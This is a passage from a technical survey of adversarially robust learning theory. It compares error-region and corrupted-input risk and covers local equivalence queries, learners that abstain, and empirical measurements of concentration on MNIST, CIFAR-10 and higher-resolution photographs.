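The only difficulty is finding a first string with label 1. Once the learner has one, it can flip each bit in turn and identify the target with n more queries. For monotone conjunctions, the string of all ones always has label 1, so a learner that may query any string needs only n queries. Gourdeau leaves open whether monotone conjunctions also have an exponential lower bound when the queries must be local.

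### Testing a hypothesis on a whole ball

Checking for errors one label at a time is slow because R_E depends on whether *any* point in the ball is an error. Suppose the target outputs 1 on only one 100-bit string and the distribution always produces the same input x. With a budget of 3, the ball around x contains 166,751 strings, and the learner may have to ask about nearly all of them.

Gourdeau and colleagues therefore introduced the local equivalence query. The learner submits a hypothesis h and a training example x. An oracle, a hypothetical source of correct answers, either confirms that h equals c throughout the ball around x or returns a counterexample, a point z in the ball where h(z) ≠ c(z). In the single-string problem, the learner submits the constant 0, and one query either reveals the target or confirms that it lies outside the ball. The idea comes from Dana Angluin's 1987 equivalence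 queries, which compare h and c on the whole input space.

If the query radius is smaller than b, no learner can handle monotone conjunctions for every distribution, even with unlimited queries. Suppose b is 3, the query radius is 2, every example is the all-zeros string, and the target is the conjunction of either the first three bits or the first four. Both conjunctions output 0 on every string within two flips of all zeros, so the learner cannot tell them apart by querying. The adversary can reach 1110…0 with three flips, and the two conjunctions disagree there. By the triangle inequality, the learner's expected R_E is at least 1/2 for one of the targets. The result extends to decision lists and half-spaces, because both classes include the monotone conjunctions. It does not apply to parities, because any two different parities disagree somewhere within one flip of every string.

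If the query radius equals b, a query checks exactly the condition that R_E scores, and distribution-free learning becomes possible for many classes.

A query radius larger than b can be worse, because the oracle can return less informative counterexamples. Suppose the target copies one of 1,024 bits, the budget is 1 and every example is again all zeros. With a query radius of 1, the learner submits the constant 0 and gets back a string whose only 1 is at the copied bit. With an unlimited radius, the oracle may return a string with 512 ones, and the learner can need ten queries.

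### The algorithm and its two costs

With a query radius of b, the learner draws m examples and submits its current hypothesis with each one. After every counterexample, it updates the hypothesis and checks the examples again. It stops once a hypothesis passes at every example and so has zero R_E on the training set. This is always achievable because c itself would pass.

**Examples.** A hypothesis with an R_E above ε passes at m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If the learner chooses from a finite class H, it therefore needs at most

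$$m=\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples. The budget does not appear in this formula. For monotone conjunctions of 10,000 bits and 5% targets, about 140,000 examples are enough for every budget and every distribution, as in ordinary learning. Without queries, a budget of 20 flips requires at least 380 billion examples even under the uniform distribution.

The number of counterexamples depends on a quantity from online learning, where inputs arrive one at a time, in any order, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. The inputs need not come from a distribution, and the learner aims to make few mistakes.

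The smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension of the class. To define it, we arrange inputs in a full binary tree, with one branch below each input for label 0 and one for label 1. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path from top to bottom matches some function in the class. An opponent can force one mistake per level by walking down this tree and always declaring the learner's prediction wrong.

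Nick Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm (1988) never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of the function class. It keeps all functions that fit the labels so far and splits them by the label they give the new input. It then predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. Each wrong prediction lowers the dimension of the remaining functions by at least one.

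Each counterexample is a mistake in this sense, so if an online algorithm makes at most M mistakes, the learner receives at most M counterexamples. The learner may have to recheck all m examples after each one, so it makes on the order of mM queries.

The formula for m assumes that the final hypothesis belongs to H, so it may not apply to the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which can output functions outside the class. The learner can instead test each hypothesis on fresh examples and accept the first one that passes ln((M + 1)/δ)/ε of them in a row. A hypothesis with an R_E above ε passes this test with probability at most δ/(M + 1), and the learner tries at most M + 1 hypotheses. It then needs at most (M + 1) ln((M + 1)/δ)/ε examples and the same number of queries.

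### Conjunctions and half-spaces

For conjunctions, the learner can use Find-S without rechecking earlier examples. Find-S drops only variables that are not in the target, so each update shrinks the error region, and examples that have already passed will still pass. Each counterexample has label 1 and removes at least one variable. In the example with 10,000 bits, the learner therefore makes at most about 150,000 queries. If negated bits are allowed, the bound is m + 2n.

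For half-spaces on bit strings, Gourdeau and colleagues use Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, which multiplies or divides weights after each mistake. If the target's weights are integers whose absolute values sum to at most W, Winnow makes on the order of W² log n mistakes. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) likewise counts each of a Winnow learner's equivalence queries as a mistake.

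For half-spaces over the real numbers, the two costs are completely separate. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that on the order of n³/ε examples are enough for a fixed δ. They consider the functions that output 1 at x if c and h disagree somewhere in the ball around x, and bound the VC dimension of this class. They describe the adversary's change to the input with n unknown numbers, one per coordinate. But only the change's components along the two weight vectors affect c and h, so two unknown numbers are enough. The same method then gives a VC dimension of order n, and the number of examples is again close to that of ordinary learning.

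The number of queries, however, has no finite bound, even for thresholds on a line. Suppose the learner knows only that the cutoff lies in some interval. Whatever cutoff it submits, the oracle can return a counterexample that leaves nearly half of the interval possible, and this can repeat forever. Gourdeau proves more generally that if a Littlestone tree of depth k fits inside one ball, some distribution forces an average of at least (k − 1)/2 counterexamples, and for thresholds k can be arbitrarily large.

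### An adversary with limited precision

Each of these halvings adds another binary digit to the counterexample. Real adversaries can't use unlimited digits, so Gourdeau and colleagues also study an adversary with precision τ. It may use a point z only if the ball of radius τ around z lies within its reach, h and c are each constant on that ball, and their labels there differ.

For thresholds between 0 and 1, a precision of 0.001 limits the number of counterexamples to 8, and a precision of 0.000001 limits it to 18. For half-spaces, the learner can use the perceptron, which corrects its weights by adding or subtracting each input it gets wrong. If no input or altered input is longer than B, the perceptron makes at most about B²/τ² mistakes.

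| Class | Examples, in order of magnitude | Local equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | n/ε | n/ε |
| Half-spaces on bits, total weight W | (n + min(n, W) log(n + W))/ε | examples × W² log n |
| Half-spaces over the reals | n³/ε, or n/ε up to a log factor | no finite bound |
| The same, with precision τ | as above | examples × B²/τ² |

The table leaves out the terms in δ.

Limits on the adversary's precision can also reduce the need for queries. With Gaussian inputs in 10,000 dimensions and a budget of 10, an R_E below 0.1 required at least 10²⁹ random examples. The errors responsible lie in a thin wedge between two almost identical boundaries. If τ is 0.1 and the ordinary error is below about 0.5%, the reachable part of the wedge is too thin to contain a ball of radius τ for 98.9% of inputs. A learner that picks a half-space through the origin can reach that ordinary error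 with about two million random examples. So in this case, the requirement of 10²⁹ examples comes from assuming that the adversary can place its points with unlimited precision.

The restriction does not make sense for some classes, such as parities. Flipping any bit in a parity changes the label, so when τ = 1, a parity of one or more bits is not constant on any ball of that radius. The adversary then has no points to use, and the problem becomes ordinary learning.

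### Who could answer such queries?

Gourdeau suggests that an attack program could replace the oracle by searching for points where h is wrong, which would make the method a form of adversarial training. But the program would need the true labels of the altered inputs, which ordinary adversarial training does not require.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies the corresponding oracle for R_C, called the perfect attack oracle. It returns a point in the ball where h differs from the label of x, so it can reject a hypothesis equal to c, which a local equivalence query would confirm.

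People can supply some of the missing labels, as they did for Tramèr and colleagues, but a search that finds no errors in a ball doesn't prove that there are none. If the learner uses a fixed search procedure instead of a true oracle, the bound on m still holds, but only for errors that the procedure would find.

Checking a ball can be a problem even in theory. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) note that earlier work often assumed that a learner can evaluate the robust loss, or gave it an oracle instead. They show that a class can be learnable by a program when there is no adversary, and robustly learnable in principle, yet not robustly learnable by any program.

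In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) compare equivalence queries to releasing a model and waiting for users to flag bad responses, which serve as counterexamples. They argue that assuming worst-case counterexamples is too pessimistic for this setting. Suppose the target outputs 1 at one of N points and the learner may only submit functions of this kind. A hostile oracle can force N − 1 queries by always returning the point the learner just guessed. If the oracle instead picks a counterexample at random, it reveals the target half the time, so the learner needs only a few queries on average.

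Braverman and colleagues prove that, for any finite class, the average number of queries is at most on the order of the Littlestone dimension, as long as the choice of counterexample does not depend on which function is the hypothesis and which is the target. Their queries cover the whole input space, so the result does not bound R_E directly. Users who report no errors have not confirmed that a ball is free of them, because they may never have tried the inputs an adversary would choose.

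### Declining to answer

A learner that can't ask for a label might still avoid an error by abstaining. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) notes that the two options are closely related, because a learner abstains on mostly the same inputs for which it would request labels.

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* derives the best strategy for a learner that must never give a wrong answer. Under R_E, the learner should answer exactly where all functions in the class that fit the sample agree. If c belongs to the class, these answers are correct whatever the adversary's budget, because an input's correct label doesn't depend on how the input was produced. R_C is more demanding because the learner sees only the altered input but must give the original's label. It can answer only if every input the adversary could have turned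 into this one has the same known label.

In the threshold problem, suppose the closest examples on either side of the cutoff are 0.498, with label 0, and 0.503, with label 1. The learner abstains between them and is right everywhere else. An adversary with a budget of 0.05 can move any input between 0.448 and 0.553 into the gap, so it can force an abstention on 10.5% of inputs. More data narrows the gap but cannot reduce this share below 10%. For half-spaces under the Gaussian distribution, an adversary with a budget of 1 can force an abstention on at least 68% of inputs. The 10% and 68% minimums match the lower bounds on R_E for a wrong cutoff or half-space, so abstaining turns errors into refusals without protecting more inputs.

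Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a refusal counts against the learner. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) counts wrong answers on test inputs, which an adversary may choose, but counts abstentions only on fresh inputs from the training distribution. The threshold learner does very well by this standard, since it gives no wrong answers and abstains on 0.5% of ordinary inputs. Half-spaces through the origin also become manageable under the Gaussian distribution, where a polynomial number of examples makes abstentions on unaltered inputs as rare as we like and the answers are correct for every budget.

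Conjunctions do not benefit in the same way. Suppose the target has 20 variables and the learner sees 140,000 uniformly random examples of 10,000 bits each. All the labels are then usually 0. For almost any new string, two conjunctions fit the sample but disagree on the string. The conjunction of all the bits that are 1 in the string outputs 1, while the conjunction of all 10,000 bits outputs 0. A learner that must never be wrong therefore has to abstain on practically every input, even without an attack. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) describes the same problem for very flexible classes and proposes a weaker, regularized guarantee that still allows some answers.

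A learner can abstain less often if it accepts some mistakes. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a stream of T inputs from an unknown distribution, into which an adversary inserts inputs of its own. Abstaining on an inserted input does not count against the learner. For any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces every learner to make on the order of either T^α wrong answers or T^(1−α) needless abstentions. With a million inputs and α = 1/2, that means on the order of a thousand wrong answers or a thousand needless abstentions.

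## Where does the gap come from, and does it reach real data?

Learning under corrupted-input risk takes fewer examples than learning under error-region risk for two reasons. First, each training label determines the correct answer throughout a whole ball under R_C, but only at a single point under R_E. Second, a guarantee under R_C only requires the learner to come close to the best hypothesis in the class, which may itself fail on most inputs. Neither reason matters much unless many inputs lie close to a change of label, so whether the lower bounds apply to images depends partly on how many images lie that close.

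### What one label settles

In the bagging proof, a minimizer whose training sample includes x_i is correct everywhere in the ball around x_i, so the vote has at most 60d failures on left-out examples. But under R_E, a hypothesis can fit x_i and still be wrong at a neighbouring point z_i.

In the example where the first two bits are always equal, suppose the target is the second bit and the minimizer always picks the first. All 2^m subsets then produce the same wrong hypothesis, and the vote fails on all m left-out examples, however large m is.

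The missing labels are the only obstacle. If each training example came with the true label of every point in its ball (5,051 labels instead of one for 100 bits and a budget of 2), a minimizer could pick a hypothesis with no R_E errors on its training examples, since c itself has none. Any hypothesis that kept x_i would again be right at z_i, and the counting argument of Hanneke and Shaeiri would work with c(z_i) in place of c(x_i). On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples would then be enough for every distribution and budget, as in ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri do not discuss this case, but it is consistent with the results on local equivalence queries, which supply the missing labels. With those queries, learning conjunctions and half-spaces takes about as many examples as ordinary learning.

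### How good is the best hypothesis?

Under R_C the learner knows which answers it should give, but these can conflict because the balls around two inputs with opposite labels may overlap. The agnostic guarantee allows for this by comparing the learner with the best hypothesis in the class, so it doesn't ensure low risk when even that hypothesis has high risk.

For Gaussian half-spaces with a budget of 3, it is almost uninformative, because every half-space through the origin has an R_C of at least 0.997. Always answering 0 gives a much lower R_C of 1/2 and needs no examples.

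No function can improve on that by more than one billionth. Pairing inputs on opposite sides of the boundary, as in the threshold example, shows that R_C is never below Φ(2b) − 1/2.

Unequal class sizes have a similar effect. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives the example of a distribution with 95% dogs and 5% cats, where a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust. Its R_C is 5% at every budget, but its R_E also includes each dog picture that the adversary can turn into a picture of a cat.

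Some researchers have weakened the benchmark further. In "tolerant" robust learning, which Hanneke and Shaeiri trace to work by Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner in 2023, the learner faces a budget of b but only has to match the best hypothesis under a slightly larger budget. Earlier bounds for this setting grew with the number of coordinates and as the difference between the two budgets shrank. Montasser notes that the bagging bound depends on neither, so a learner no longer needs the weaker benchmark to get a sample size linear in d.

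### A bound that connects the two theories

The following bound is a new calculation rather than a published theorem, but it takes only two steps. Suppose the class contains c. The true concept has an R_C of η, the unstable mass, so the best R_C in the class is at most η. The agnostic theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri then bounds the learner's R_C by η plus a term that vanishes as m grows. Since R_E exceeds R_C by at most η, the same learner satisfies

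$$R_E\le2\eta+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ.

If label stability holds everywhere, η is zero and only the last term remains. The 2026 upper bound then applies in full to R_E. It also no longer needs the assumption that some hypothesis has an R_C of zero, because c does.

This argument cannot improve on the factor of 2. Suppose 10% of inputs have label 0 but lie next to a point with label 1 that never occurs naturally, another 10% have label 1 and are stable, and the remaining 80% have label 0 and are stable. The constant 0 has an R_E of 20%, but its R_C is 10%, the same as c's, so a learner can output it and still meet the guarantee.

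By the bound, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to reach a target error of ε whenever η is at most ε/4. So a problem can be much harder under R_E than in ordinary learning only if more than a fraction ε/4 of its inputs lie within reach of a different true label. Diochnos and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound on the number of examples needed to reach even an R_E of 0.9. A polynomial number would be enough for that target if η stayed below some fixed value under 0.45, so their lower bound can only apply to problems where η is about 0.45 or more.

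The hard problems in the literature have an unstable mass this large. In the lower bound for conjunctions with a budget of 10, η is 0.59. For Gaussian half-spaces, a budget of 1% of the typical input length gives the following values.

| Dimension n | Budget b | η | Upper limit on R_E with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.68 | none |
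| 1,000,000 | 10 | practically 1 | none |

High dimension makes the problem hard here because the same percentage change moves more inputs across the true boundary as the dimension grows. If the budget stays at 0.05 instead, η is 4% in every dimension. A number of examples proportional to n then brings R_E down to 8% plus a small remainder, but no number of examples can guarantee an R_E below 2%, so data beyond the ordinary requirement would hardly help.

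The bound assumes that c belongs to a class of known VC dimension. In image recognition, c is human judgment, and no known class of moderate VC dimension contains it.

### The case for each benchmark

Diochnos and colleagues stress that a realizable problem stays realizable under R_E, so a high risk after training means the learner has failed to find a zero-risk function in its class. They also point out that earlier researchers studying R_C sought a classifier close to the best robust one without establishing how good that one is, and they ask when a learner can make the *total* R_C small.

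The R_C benchmark is weak only when no hypothesis in the class does well. The square-root term in Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem shrinks with the lowest risk in the class, so the guarantee is strongest when a good robust classifier exists. A learner can also measure its R_C on fresh examples, which shows whether the result is good even when the guarantee is nearly empty. The R_E benchmark is perfect, but the learner may have no information about how to reach it, as the two-bit example shows.

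By the bound with η, the total R_C is at most η plus a vanishing term if the class contains c, so stable labels for most inputs are sufficient for a low total risk. They aren't necessary, because a classifier that always answers "dog" has a low R_C however unstable the labels are.

Pal and colleagues prove a necessary condition for a low R_C. They scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. If a classifier has an R_C of at most δ at budget b, then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its inputs in a region whose volume is at most e^(−nb) times the volume that the classifier assigns to that class.

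The proof concerns the inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that the adversary cannot push out of their class's region. These all lie at least a distance b inside the region. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result about the volumes of sets, removing a layer of thickness b from an n-dimensional region leaves at most (1 − b)^n of its volume. With 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, and b = 0.01, that is about four parts in 100 trillion.

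Pal and colleagues call such a distribution "concentrated", which is confusing because it means nearly the opposite of concentration of measure. A later paper uses the clearer term "localized". Localization alone is not sufficient for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues show that it becomes sufficient if the regions of different classes are also more than 2b apart, except for a small share of inputs.

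In their example, the inputs lie on a sphere. One class surrounds a point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. A half-space can separate the two. With a budget of 0.01, the adversary can push only the outer tenth of the first class across the boundary, and in high dimension almost none of the second class is close enough to cross. If the classes are equally common, R_C is about 5%. The unstable mass is also about 5%, so an ordinary number of examples can bring R_E close to 10% or lower, even in a million dimensions.

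### How far sets of images expand

According to the concentration argument, a small error region must come close to nearly every input. Diochnos and colleagues proved their lower bounds for idealized distributions and left open whether similar ones hold for images or voice. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to check this on real data. The method searches for a set that contains at least a given share of the images but grows as little as possible when expanded by the budget. Any such set could be the error region of some classifier, so if the search finds one that hardly grows, concentration alone cannot force a high R_E.

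When the budget limits the change to each pixel, the method selects the images with the closest neighbours, groups them into clusters and covers each cluster with a box. The error region is everything outside the boxes. On CIFAR-10, this gave an error region containing 5.94% of the test images. Expanding the region by the standard budget of 8/255 raised that share to 18.13%.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for half-spaces instead and found regions that grow much less. They looked for directions in which the images vary a lot but the adversary can move them only a little. Each entry in the table gives the share of test inputs in the region before and after expansion.

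| Data and budget | 2019 method | 2021 method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |
| Gaussian, 784 coordinates, 1.0 | 6.21% → 89.75% | 5.20% → 26.37% |

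The Gaussian row is a control because the correct answer is known from theory. Expanding a region with 5% probability gives a region with at least 25.95% probability. The search with half-spaces came within half a percentage point of that minimum, so it works well in this case.

Correlations between pixels help explain why images expand less. An adversary who can change each pixel by 8/255 can change a photograph's average brightness by at most 3% of the full range, but photographs differ by much more than that. The adversary therefore can't move most other photographs into a region such as "the darkest 5% of photographs". If the 784 pixels were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be only 1/28 of a single pixel's, so shifting every pixel by one standard deviation in the same direction would move the average by 28 of the average's standard deviations.

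All the figures are upper limits on how much expansion is unavoidable, because a better search might find a region that grows less. They also apply to smaller error rates, since allowing a smaller region can only lower the minimum size after expansion. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, concentration therefore cannot make an R_E above roughly 6% unavoidable for classifiers with an ordinary error of 5% or less. The exponential lower bound requires tiny error regions to expand to nearly all inputs, but the least expansive regions found on these datasets grow far less.

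This removes one proof of a lower bound, but it doesn't show that a learner can succeed. Both teams note that finding a classifier with such a favourable error region may be very hard or impossible. An actual error region can also expand much faster than the best one, as it does for conjunctions.

On CIFAR-10, a real network did much worse under attack than the favourable regions Mahloujifar and colleagues found. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an ordinary error of 12.70% and failed on 52.96% of images under attack, while a region of similar size, 14.22%, grew to only 29.21%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the network failed on 10.70% of images under attack and the best region grew to 8.28%, so Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the network was close to the limit.

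The MNIST comparison mixes the two risks, since the 8.28% is an R_E and the attack rate is an R_C. Tramèr and colleagues' experiment found that at least 21% of digits are unstable at this budget. Since R_E + R_C is at least the unstable share η, a network with an R_C of 10.70% on such digits must have an R_E of at least 10%, and possibly far more. The later search also found a region that grows to only 1.75%, so the network was not close to the limit set by concentration.

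### Errors on ambiguous images

A region that expands slowly may be an unlikely place for a classifier's errors. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, consider two Gaussian clusters with opposite labels. The small region that expands least is a half-space on the side of one cluster farthest from the other. Inputs there are the easiest to classify, so no reasonable learning algorithm would misclassify exactly those inputs.

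They therefore require the error region to contain images that people find ambiguous. They measure an image's uncertainty using a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's uncertainty is 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. For example, if the official label is cat, and 90% of people choose cat and 10% choose dog, the uncertainty is 0.2. The average over all test images is below 0.1, while the images that leading robust networks got wrong averaged 0.17 to 0.23.

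For classifiers with an ordinary error of at least 8%, the estimated limit on accuracy under attack at 8/255 fell from 90% to about 82% when Zhang and Evans required an average of at least 0.17. The best network at the time reached 66%, and one from Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024.

The 82% comes from a search that places boxes one at a time and may miss better regions. For the limit that ignores label information, using half-spaces in place of a similar search had already raised the estimate from about 82% to over 93%, at an ordinary error of 5%. The limit with label information could rise too, and it would then account for less of the networks' failures.

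Zhang and Evans also tested whether a network does better if it declines to answer on ambiguous images. Leaving out the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty raised one network's accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 60.4%. Leaving out 2% could have raised it to 60.7% at most, so the network was already failing on nearly all of the excluded images. But they are too few to explain why it failed on 40% of the test set.

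### Larger photographs

These measurements use images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, but the lower bounds describe what happens as the dimension grows. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the same pictures at several resolutions. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten AI image generators.

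They first measured localization. For each class, they fitted a box around all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), scaled so that the full range of pixel values has volume 1. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, which correspond to volumes of roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰.

The rise may be partly an artefact, because a box around few images relative to the number of dimensions tends to be too narrow. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers turned the 300 photographs in each seed class into about 30,000 by rotating, cropping and filtering them. That is ten times the number of dimensions at the lowest resolution but barely more than the 27,648 at the highest. The researchers describe the extra images as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample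 of the class.

Even the smallest λ is large enough to defeat a well-known impossibility theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. The theorem says that an input of a given class is misclassified or has an adversarial example with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}},$$

where γ is the mean squared change per pixel value and U is the highest density of the class. A class confined to a volume of e^(−λn) has a U of at least e^(λn), so in high dimension the bound is informative only if πγ exceeds λ. With λ = 0.80, the adversary would have to change pixels by about half their full range. Typical attacks in the study changed them by 1% or less.

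Localization doesn't rule out concentration of measure, however. If we halved the contrast of every photograph, the box's volume would shrink by a factor of 2^n, and λ would rise by 0.69. The photographs would also be closer together, so an attack of a given size would reach more of them. Bounds that depend on density fail when the volume is tiny, but the lower bounds for R_E depend on how sets expand, which this study did not measure for large photographs.

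Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 16 networks at each of four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and measured the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Attacks became easier as resolution increased. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet on the seed photographs, the required change fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 30. For an adversarially trained classifier built on the image model CLIP, it fell by a factor of nearly 6.

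For the EfficientNet, these figures correspond to Euclidean lengths of about 2.9 at the lowest resolution and 3.2 at the highest, although the dimension grew from 12,288 to 480,000. Gaussian inputs follow the same pattern, since the length needed to reach an error region of fixed probability does not grow with n. But the resemblance doesn't establish that concentration is the cause. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from how neural networks are built.
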